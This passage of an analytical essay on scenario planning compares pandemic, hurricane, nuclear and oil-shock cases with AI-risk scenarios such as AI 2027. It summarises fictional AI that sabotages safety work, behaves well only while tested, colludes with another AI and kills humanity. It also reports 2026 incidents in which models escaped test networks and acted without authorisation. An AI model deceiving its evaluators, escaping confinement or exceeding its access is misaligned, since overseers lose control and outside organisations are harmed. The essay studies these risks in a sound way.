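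Some of the faults would have done as much damage in an influenza pandemic, the scenario officials had planned for. England held 3.8 million masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April because the rest were too old. The stockpile had almost no gowns until February 2020, eight months after an advisory committee had recommended buying 20 million. England kept all its pandemic supplies in a single warehouse in Merseyside, packed so deep that one official called it "effectively a deep-freeze". Influenza also kills people in care homes, so any failure to protect them would have mattered in an influenza pandemic too. These were failures to prepare for the scenario officials had chosen, and planning for more scenarios would not have kept the masks from expiring.

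The scenario was also severe enough. More than 200,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19, far fewer than the 820,000 in the plan, although lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down. The planners were wrong about how the disease would spread, how long it would last and whether anybody could slow it. If Hancock was right that the larger error was assuming spread was inevitable, a coronavirus scenario with the same assumption would have led to no more laboratories than the influenza one did.

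### Was the pandemic foreseeable?

Hallett concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable, and that the health department and the secretariat had made a fundamental error by leaving it out of the risk assessments. She rejected the claim by several witnesses and government departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", Taleb's term for a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have expected. The World Health Organization had listed both SARS and MERS among the diseases in urgent need of research in 2017 and 2018, and had added "Disease X" to represent an unknown infection. British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016.

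Hallett is right that people could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, though the risk was less obvious then than it is now. The World Health Organization's lists also included Ebola, Zika and several other diseases. Experts across the Western world told their governments that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is. If officials in 2018 could have planned for only one pandemic, influenza would have been the right choice, but they were wrong to plan for only one.

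The case is therefore weak evidence about unanticipated causes. Specialists had listed coronaviruses and worried about them, and the risk assessments mentioned SARS. Officials could have added a scenario for a new respiratory virus that people spread before they feel ill, without naming the virus. Their method left out a danger that someone had already identified, as the imaginary hospital did when it left the cyberattack out of its stories.

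Derbyshire (2022), in *Increasing preparedness for extreme events using plausibility-based scenario planning*, draws a different lesson from the pandemic. He thinks it strengthens the case for planning by plausibility, because a low probability can discourage preparation. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British system in 2021, also wanted likelihood to count for less in deciding priorities. Giving likelihood less weight is sensible for very rare events, but low probability doesn't explain what happened in Britain. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over a decade (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and ranked it as the gravest civil emergency the country faced. The reasonable worst case was also meant to be plausible, and choosing one plausible scenario led officials to overlook others.

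### Lessons that nobody carried out

The government had also rehearsed pandemics, which exposed faults in its preparations. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, an imaginary MERS outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had controlled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea, a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them but never produced the briefing or planned for quarantine.

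Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 participants over three days. Its scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that was infecting up to half the population. The virus was already everywhere, so nobody could practise stopping it. Cygnus still exposed serious weaknesses, above all in social care, and its organisers concluded that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. They recorded 22 detailed lessons, but work on 14 of them was still incomplete in June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

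Both exercises support the claim that a concrete story can expose faults in a plan. They are weaker evidence that a story finds more faults than a direct search. In 2003, 13 years before Alice, Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that the UK needed a connected network of laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. He had just watched SARS spread abroad, but he drew up his list without a workshop, by considering what any serious outbreak would require. The government did not act on his list either.

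Part of the reason was that from 2018 officials moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, the worst-case plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board meant to carry out the lessons of Cygnus did not meet for a year. Yet Yellowhammer also left the government with about 15,000 more staff, larger stocks of some medicines and a better understanding of its suppliers. Oliver Dowden, one of the ministers responsible, said it had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, so preparing for one scenario seems to have both delayed and helped the response to another.

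### Would more scenarios have cost too much?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the inquiry its most direct defence of the single scenario. She said nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The British approach was to use a scenario to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Writing several scenarios for pandemics would have taken too many people, and the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, similarly said her department could not have prepared a detailed economic plan for every contingency.

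Planners can create another scenario by changing one assumption in an existing one, which takes very little work. Hallett thinks a pandemic strategy should have covered diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent of the people who fall ill. If half of 67 million people fell ill, that would mean between 3,350 and 3,350,000 deaths, a calculation that takes a minute. Officials could also have asked what would change if the wave lasted six months, if people without symptoms spread the disease, or if contact tracing worked. Any of these questions would have cast doubt on a stockpile designed for 15 weeks and for patients with symptoms.

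Even a full set of scenarios looks cheap compared with the pandemic. According to Hallett, the Treasury estimated in May 2026 that government spending as a result of Covid-19 would come to £385 billion. If a pandemic that expensive has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, its average cost is about £11.5 billion a year. Suppose a team of scenario writers cost £1 million a year. It would pay for itself by reducing that average cost by one part in ten thousand. But this calculation overstates the value of scenario writing, because it considers only the risk that materialised. The secretariat would have needed similar teams for many other risks, and most of their work would never have proved useful.

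Hammond's argument is stronger if there were too few people to do the work that scenarios call for. Officials had failed to finish most of the tasks from a single influenza exercise, and three more scenarios might have produced more unfinished tasks. Buying equipment separately for each scenario would also have cost far more than writing the scenarios. The best argument for several scenarios is that officials could have compared them and first bought whatever all of them required, such as laboratory capacity that could expand quickly.

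Her own approach required that too. A government can adapt its capabilities to an unexpected disease only if it has them, and the influenza scenario had given nobody a reason to build large-scale testing or tracing. Officials had a slogan for the idea, "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody had checked whether it held for a disease unlike flu.

### What the government has changed

In 2022 the government added more generic pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment. Hallett welcomed this but thought the work incomplete. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for moving from single worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, with attention to prevention and to how one emergency can worsen another. They also call for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and for "red teams", groups of outsiders who challenge official plans.

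The first large exercise under this approach was Pegasus, in 2025. It took place on three days in September and October, which covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a disease, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that publishes parliamentary records. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, an article from an association of health service estates managers, calls Pegasus the largest pandemic exercise in British history and reports that every government department took part. Because Pegasus began when the disease first appeared, participants could practise trying to stop it, which Cygnus had not allowed.

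The exercise still used only one disease, an imaginary enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The statement to the UK Parliament says that the lessons will apply to many diseases and ways of spreading. This may be true, but officials believed the same about the lessons from planning for influenza. A national exercise can hardly follow five viruses at once, so it is sensible to use a different virus each time and, between exercises, to check on paper which lessons would fail for a virus that behaves differently.

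In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that interim findings from the first three phases would feed into a new strategy and that a full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. The government says the new strategy prepares for "different scenarios" and will build up the country's capabilities between now and 2030, but is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that a separate response plan was already in development in 2025. Ministers have also committed about £1 billion and are drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", according to Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

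These changes directly address the reliance on influenza. It is harder to judge whether officials will carry out the lessons of Pegasus more faithfully than those of Cygnus. Before Pegasus, 17 of the local groups that coordinate emergency services took part in a smaller rehearsal. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that these groups complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. Hallett had described similar shortages in the years before 2020.

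### Hurricane Pam

Louisiana had an even closer rehearsal for its disaster than Britain did. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency brought together about 300 officials to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the exercise, water flowed over the levees around New Orleans and flooded the city to a depth of at least ten feet. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded about four-fifths of the city. The most important physical difference was that Katrina's floodwater broke through the city's defences instead of only flowing over them.

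Officials therefore had nearly the right scenario. *A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), a US Senate committee report, found that they had long known that perhaps 100,000 residents had no car. Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport but had done nothing to prepare. City officials had negotiated with train and riverboat operators but had no contracts in place when the storm came. The planning that started with Pam was also unfinished, partly because federal money for follow-up workshops had run short.

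The exercise had some value, because rescuers used parts of the plans that participants had drafted for search and medical care. But Pam's organisers had concentrated on what to do once the city was under water, and had spent much less time on how people without cars would leave beforehand. An accurate scenario can still lead planners to focus on the wrong part of a disaster.

The evacuation of people with cars went much better. About a million people left the region, helped by a traffic plan that used both sides of the motorways for outgoing traffic. The state had revised that plan after Hurricane Ivan caused severe traffic jams in September 2004. Ivan threatened New Orleans but missed it, and it seems to have changed the evacuation more in one weekend than the Pam exercise had in a week of workshops. The exercise had caused nobody any hardship, whereas drivers who had sat in a jam for ten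 hours during Ivan could complain to their governor.

This case counts against the optimistic belief that people will repair a weakness once they have seen it clearly. It gives critics of scenario planning little support, because a plan based on general resilience would also have needed signed contracts for buses.

### Fukushima

TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, prepared for too small a tsunami. The original design allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, and TEPCO later raised the figure to about 6. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached roughly 14 metres at the site, where four of the six reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The earthquake had already cut the power lines. The water then disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators, along with switchboards and many of the batteries. Without electricity, the cooling systems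 failed and fuel melted in three reactors.

Fukushima had several generators because any one of them might fail, and duplicates are an effective defence against separate faults. They are much less effective against a single event that disables them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. To take invented figures, suppose that a reactor has two generators and that each fails to start in one emergency in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. Now suppose that in one emergency in 1,000 a flood reaches the room that holds them both. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the flood, and a third generator in the same room would hardly reduce it. At Fukushima, the same wave flooded the basements that held most of the generators.

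An investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that those responsible could have foreseen and prevented it. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might exceed 15 metres at the site, but managers regarded the estimate as hypothetical and asked for more research. They then had a nearly correct scenario and did not act on it, so the problem was not only reliance on the wrong scenario.

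A higher sea wall would have stopped this wave, but a plan for losing all power would have helped no matter what caused the loss. Under Japanese safety guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long loss of both mains and backup power, on the grounds that one or the other would soon be restored. Yet a flood, a fire or an attack could each cause such a loss. Planners could have identified the possibility by imagining a large tsunami and following the water into the basement, or by asking what would happen if every generator stopped.

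### What inquiries cannot compare

Inquiries are good at showing how an assumption led to a decision. Hallett had the power to demand documents and examined more than 18,000 for her first report, so her account of how assuming one wave of influenza led to a 15-week supply of masks is reliable. It is much harder for any inquiry to show that a different planning method would have produced a better result.

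Governments seldom investigate plans that worked or that nobody needed, so inquiries reveal little about how often a planning method fails. If an influenza pandemic had arrived in 2020, nobody would have held an inquiry into the missing coronavirus scenario. Britain did review its response to swine flu, which turned out to be mild, and Hine found the response "proportionate and effective". Hallett thinks this outcome gave officials a false sense of security, so a review of a success can mislead as badly as a review of a failure.

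Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an event's outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. TEPCO received other studies and estimates besides the 2008 calculation that now looks like an unmistakable warning, and judging its managers fairly would require knowing how many alarming figures had turned out to be wrong. Witnesses also have reputations to protect. Hancock, who told the inquiry how bad the influenza strategy was, had been responsible for it for a year and a half before Covid-19 arrived.

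Inquiries have no control groups, but some can make rough comparisons with other countries. South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing and isolation quickly in early 2020, and witnesses told Hallett that Britain could have learned from them. Both governments had strengthened their systems after deadly outbreaks of MERS and SARS, so their success is better evidence for learning from real disasters than for any method of writing scenarios. They also differed from Britain in many other ways, including which border and quarantine measures their citizens would accept.

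Japan's Onagawa nuclear power station was nearer than Fukushima to the centre of the earthquake and met a wave of similar height, but its reactors shut down safely. Its builders had taken more account of historical tsunamis than Fukushima's had, and put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. One of its outside power lines also survived, which was partly luck. Comparing two plants cannot show how much the higher ground helped and how much the surviving line did, but it does show that people working at about the same time, with similar technology, could prepare for a larger wave.

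### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

No inquiry examined scenario planning's most famous success, at Shell. In September 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's senior managers with scenarios in which oil became scarce and expensive. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States, and by January the official price had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Shell's admirers say the company adjusted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about this possibility.

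The planners argued that several of the largest exporters were already earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep pumping more oil each year, while consumers were counting on ever more of it. Wack considered a sharp rise in price almost inevitable and thought that only its timing and trigger were uncertain. He had found a pressure common to many possible crises, and the argument held even though the planners had not predicted the embargo or the war that triggered the rise.

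There is good reason to doubt how much Shell's scenarios achieved. Most accounts come from people who worked on them or later sold the method to others. Wack himself recalled that all of Shell's main decision-makers had seen the scenarios, but only a minority were really acting on them. The scenarios also included futures without a crisis, and planners who describe several contrasting futures have a good chance of getting one right. Companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly have had less reason to publish their experience.

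Other people reached the same conclusion without Shell's method. In April 1973 James Akins, an American diplomat who specialised in oil, warned in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that a shortage was coming and that producers could use oil as a weapon. The US government was still badly prepared when the embargo began six months later. If Shell did better, it may be because Wack spent months with the managers who approved new refineries and tankers, working out what scarce oil would mean for each decision.

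## How scenarios are used for catastrophic AI risk

Shell's planners could draw on decades of experience with oil producers, but people planning for an AI catastrophe have no earlier one to learn from, and they disagree about what the dangerous systems would be like. Many of them write scenarios, and the best known has attracted most of the general objections to linear scenarios.

### One story with two endings

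*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, so each system helps build a more capable one. China steals one of them in February 2027, which intensifies an arms race already under way. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which outperforms every human AI researcher and has goals that its makers did not intend. Safety staff find signs that it is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower tells the press. In October a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on its decision. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own interests, the successor strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the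 AI that replaces them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people remain in control.

AI 2027 is a scenario with two endings. Its writers began in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for "predictive accuracy" and recommended neither ending, but warned that the story was one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

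AI Futures Project wrote the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* second, from the same branching point as the first. The two endings therefore share everything before October 2027, including a single company with a clear lead over its American rivals. A reader who compares them learns what the oversight committee's vote might change, but not what would happen if several companies were level. The group's later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this possibility by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

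### Why the likeliest next step makes an unlikely story

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shares the fear expressed in *AI 2027* that AI will kill everyone within a few years, but in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He compares the method to planning a building project by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Projects planned this way usually run late because the plans leave out accidents. A war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack, tariffs on computer chips or the arrest of a chief executive may each be unlikely, but something of the kind will probably happen. Harms also thinks surprises can slow AI down by more than they can speed it up.

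The error can be large. In a hypothetical project with ten stages, each stage will most likely take one month but has a one in four chance of taking three. Someone who always picks the most likely next step will describe a project that finishes in ten months. This is the most likely sequence of events, but it has only about a 6 per cent chance of happening, and the median project takes 14 months.

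Harms knows of no good solution. Adding a particular war would make the story more realistic in one way, since the real future will contain surprises, but less likely to come true, because that war probably won't happen. He expected readers to conclude in hindsight that the story moved too fast, and he wished its authors had said so more prominently. He also predicted a messier world than the one in the story, with fiercer competition, weaker security and more AI agents out of control.

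The story's smoothness hardly matters to somebody who wants to know whether AI could become dangerous at all, but it could mislead a government that is deciding when to act. Officials who took the story's dates literally would reject any measure that needs five years to work. Harms thinks people may still have decades, and that some planning should go into futures in which AI develops slowly.

### Acting on a forecast that may be wrong

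A blogger who writes as titotal criticised both the forecast and how people used it. He found that the estimate of when AI would automate programming relied on a growth curve that the authors had barely justified. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, later released an updated model that dealt with some of the faults. But titotal also objected to people basing serious life decisions on such a model. He wanted plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and warned against actions that would turn out very badly if the forecast were wrong.

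A published reply accepted much of the technical criticism but disputed the advice. It argued that doing nothing is also a bet, and that far more people were ignoring AI than overreacting to it. In policy work, there may also be no plan that suits every forecast. Someone who expects human-level AI in a few years should get into government quickly, while someone who expects it in thirty years could spend the first ten acquiring expertise.

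This argument is persuasive for careers, because a person can follow only one at a time, but less so for governments, which can fund both an emergency plan and a long research programme. Still, the reply is right that titotal's advice needs more detail. Anyone who recommends robust plans has to name some and show that they would do enough good if the alarming forecast came true.

### How the forecast has done so far

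The story includes many dated claims so that people can check them, and in February 2026 its authors graded the ones for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
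| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure would have been 75 per cent if the authors had taken a simple average of all 15 numerical predictions. They averaged by category instead because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. One important measure, the length of programming task that AI could complete reliably, also had two possible scores. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

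An outsider's post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, looked at a test in which AI operates a computer. The best model scored 62 per cent in late September 2025, three points below the score predicted for August, and the post calls this remarkably accurate. But the forecast appeared only four months before August, which makes the result less impressive.

Progress then sped up. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July the group's preliminary estimate of the overall pace had risen to about 75 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups of forecasters over 18 months and found that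 most had underestimated progress, including people with excellent records of forecasting world politics. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. So although the *AI 2027* scenario ran somewhat ahead of events, it was a better guide than many cautious forecasts.

These scores cover the most predictable part of the story. Up to 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test results, and it warns that its uncertainty grows sharply after that. The catastrophe depends on decisions by spies, presidents and a divided committee. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and found that its technical forecasts had largely come true while its political and cultural ones mostly had not. If the same is true of *AI 2027*, governments can learn more from it about how soon they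 may face a decision than about how anyone will decide.

### Using a story to test a policy

AI Futures Project also argues that detailed scenarios expose flaws in a policy. This argument does not depend on the scenarios coming true. The group's essay on scenario scrutiny describes several proposals that it thinks would fail when tested against a detailed scenario.

One example is the advice to "beat China" to human-level AI. Suppose the United States wins by a year. China then begins a crash programme, and the Americans have twelve months to sabotage it, bargain with China or do nothing. The US government does not have a strategy until it chooses among these. Another example is retraining people whose jobs disappear. Retraining helped after earlier inventions because there was other work to move to, but a general-purpose AI might soon learn that work too.

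The writer also has to check whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. If two countries wanted to race before they signed a treaty on AI safety, each will probably look for ways to cheat on it. This test has limits, since leaders do not always act rationally. Harms thinks *AI 2027* portrays governments as saner and more predictable than they are.

The authors admit that they simplified these proposals, which makes the proposals easy to criticise. The fault they found in a plan of their own is better evidence. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before machines can outperform the best programmers, they realised that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop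 it, and the discovery changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue first.

Defenders of scenarios say a concrete story makes this kind of discovery possible, but this is a single case and comes from people who favour the method. The story may also have been unnecessary. Arms-control negotiators have asked for decades how each side would verify a treaty, and one of them could have raised the problem after reading a one-page summary.

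Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and describe it as a recommendation. In it, firm action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, complains that rival proposals stay abstract so as to fit many possible futures, which makes their contradictions harder to find. This is a real problem for anyone who wants robust plans, since a proposal can seem to suit every future merely because it is too vague to fail in any of them. Larsen would like to see many competing scenarios, including some for other people's plans.

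### What the authors concede

The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of scenarios. Readers cannot easily tell which details the writers are sure of or which the conclusion depends on, so they may argue about trivia. Busy officials want a short list of ideas, but a long story takes hours to read. Writers may also gain confidence from being specific while remaining confused about whatever they skipped.

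The authors think "perhaps the biggest" risk is anchoring too much on one scenario, partly because of the simulation heuristic. To counter this, they suggest favouring policies that would also work in other plausible futures and writing many scenarios with different starting conditions.

The second remedy takes a lot of time. *AI 2040* took most of the group's time for a year, and few governments would assign a team to one story for that long, let alone to ten. British officials gave a similar reason for not writing more pandemic scenarios. The group says even a single page is better than nothing. Short variations on a long story may be the more realistic way to avoid anchoring.

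Anchoring can also distort how a policy is tested. The essay tests laws that would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause against the scenario in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain must either keep using a system it may lose control of or let China catch up, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects its choice. But this shows only that liability would do little in that scenario. It might do much more if AI caused many smaller accidents. The essay acknowledges this and suggests that supporters of such a law write a scenario in which it matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far they had to bend events to make the law useful. Without this second test, a government could reject a good policy because it failed in a scenario it was not suited to.

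### Many routes to an AI catastrophe

Other researchers began by listing routes to catastrophe. In 2018 Kaj Sotala published a paper on "disjunctive scenarios" because he thought people who worried about AI concentrated too much on one story, in which a single system rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. He broke the story into parts and looked for alternatives to each. There could be one dangerous system or many. A system might escape from its makers, or they might release it because it was profitable. It might gain complete control, or only enough power to do enormous damage.

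*AI 2027* follows one route through a list like this. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain is already giving it more and more responsibility. Safeguards against escape would therefore achieve little in that scenario, though they would be essential in others.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated the risk as conjunctive, arguing that a catastrophe by 2070 would require six claims all to be true. The first was that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that make plans and pursue goals. He gave the claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Their product is about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, replied that disaster was disjunctive, because a good outcome needs several things to go right at once and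 failure at any one of them would be enough for disaster. Researchers must learn to make AI do what people intend, the organisation that builds it must use it well, and the rest of the world must be in a state that allows this to succeed.

The two models are more alike than they seem, because each of Carlsmith's claims covers many possible events. One claim is that some systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, which would be true whether they did so by hacking, by persuasion or by running factories that people had handed over to them. His six claims therefore cover many routes, unlike the story of OpenBrain, which is right only if every detail is. Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about how likely people are to get through each stage safely. A planner who agrees with Carlsmith can hope to prevent the catastrophe by making one of the six claims false, while one who agrees with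 Soares needs several successes.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another philosopher, has questioned whether an AI catastrophe must involve one decisive event. In a paper that first appeared in 2024, she contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society. It could survive each of these harms alone, but together they leave it unable to withstand a shock that it could once have absorbed. No single step clearly calls for action. Someone who builds a scenario by working backwards from the final shock may blame the shock and miss the years of damage that made it fatal. Kasirzadeh uses a scenario herself to explain the idea, which suggests that scenarios can still be useful but need to include slow changes as well as dramatic ones.

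Between August 2024 and April 2025, staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, identified 25 factors that could shape the development of AI. They eventually published five scenarios with ten endings, a much wider range than two endings that share a past. But even if each factor could turn out in only two ways, there would be more than 33 million combinations. Five scenarios can cover very few of these, so their value depends on whether they differ in ways that would change what a government should do.

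### Turning the stories into numbers

Some researchers have tried to estimate how likely the routes are. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted risk assessment methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors start with what an AI system can do and what it has access to, then trace how these could lead to harm to society. They also work backwards from the harm to its possible causes. They rate the likelihood and severity of each danger in bands and record the assumptions behind each rating. Wisakanto and her colleagues say that existing assessments often test a few selected dangers without seriously trying to cover all the pathways.

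Also in 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. Each model divides an attack into steps. Experts then estimate how much AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In an invented example, 100 attacks a year with a 10 per cent success rate and £1 million of damage per success would cost an average of £10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attacks and raised the success rate to 15 per cent, the average would rise to £30 million. The experts are unsure of every figure, so they give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these to calculate the spread of results.

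This makes the experts' reasoning much easier to check than a bare estimate, because a critic can challenge one step without rejecting the whole. But the result covers only the routes included in the models. Readers who see a careful range of figures may forget this, just as the mechanics overlooked the missing branches of their fault tree.

### A crisis of unknown cause

RAND, where Kahn developed his scenarios, has tried hiding the cause of a crisis from the people who must respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times from the spring of 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise an American president. In the first half of the two-hour session, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody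 knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to close down networks, and they could hardly cooperate that closely with China while mobilising against it.

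A planner who had prepared for only one of these stories might therefore have made matters worse. Preparing without considering causes would also have been inadequate, because the most important decision depended on the cause. So the players asked for a way to find out quickly who or what was behind an attack, and whether it was deliberate or accidental.

They also found "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening defences for essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures partly answer the claim that robust plans for AI may not exist, though the players doubted that the government could currently carry out the measures. It did not know which systems it could shut down, and it would need the companies that owned them to cooperate.

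The exercise is better evidence about what worries informed people than about what would work. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the rest were current or former officials. The exercise had no comparison group that discussed the same problem without a story. The second half assumed that a rogue AI could spread around the world, so players unsurprisingly asked for ways to fight one. Smith and colleagues plan to run the exercise again with some of the missing capabilities in place, which would show whether the players' decisions improve. RAND has since held similar exercises abroad. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

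### The security tests of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a small test of how well this work had covered the possible routes. AI companies measure their models' hacking ability by having them attack practice networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four such tests went wrong. Testers told versions of Claude, the company's AI model, that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

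The main story of *AI 2027* and its race ending contain no such route. They do include AI that is extremely good at hacking, as well as confusion between tests and reality, but in the opposite direction. Agent-4 recognises when its makers are testing it and behaves well until the test is over, whereas Claude treated the real world as a test. Sotala's routes out of confinement, escape and deliberate release, are close but don't quite fit, since nobody meant to let the models out and the models did not have to break out. Barrett's models start with a human attacker, and here there was none. Harms had predicted poor security and more rogue agents, which was broadly right, but he did not describe how this would happen. The RAND exercise allowed for an accident of this kind only because it left the cause open at first.

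Leaving out one route is a minor failing, since none of these writers claimed to have listed everything and the incidents were far from catastrophic. It matters more that preparing for the scenarios could have helped. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers the theft of its model because a monitoring system detects an unusual transfer of data. A company that had responded to this scene by putting an alarm on every outgoing connection, including those from its test networks, could have stopped Claude early. Anthropic instead found the incidents by searching its records afterwards. It reported three in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered in August that it had missed a fourth, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

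Two other cases that summer show that the same kind of harm can arise in different ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

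An alarm on outgoing connections would have helped when the network was misconfigured and when the models broke out. It would have done little in the British test, where the testers expected the model to use the internet and would have needed to monitor what it did there. A company could have installed the alarm because of a story about Chinese spies, or because an engineer who had never read the story asked how anyone would know if a test network was no longer sealed.

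## Scenario methods that leave the cause open

An engineer can ask how people would notice that a sealed test network had been opened, without first deciding who might open it. Several planning methods turn this way of thinking into a procedure. Some start from the damage and look for causes afterwards, while others never look for causes. Most of these methods have been illustrated with examples far more often than they have been tested.

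The imaginary hospital can show how they differ. Suppose that for a month it has no mains power and no deliveries, and many of its staff cannot come to work. The scenario gives no cause. The hospital has enough generator fuel for ten days and enough medicines for fourteen. Its intensive-care unit employs 80 nurses and needs 56 of them to cover every shift, so it can run with up to 30 per cent absent. The four earlier stories were about new variants and nurses' pay, and none of them involved the power supply.

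### Working backwards from the worst result

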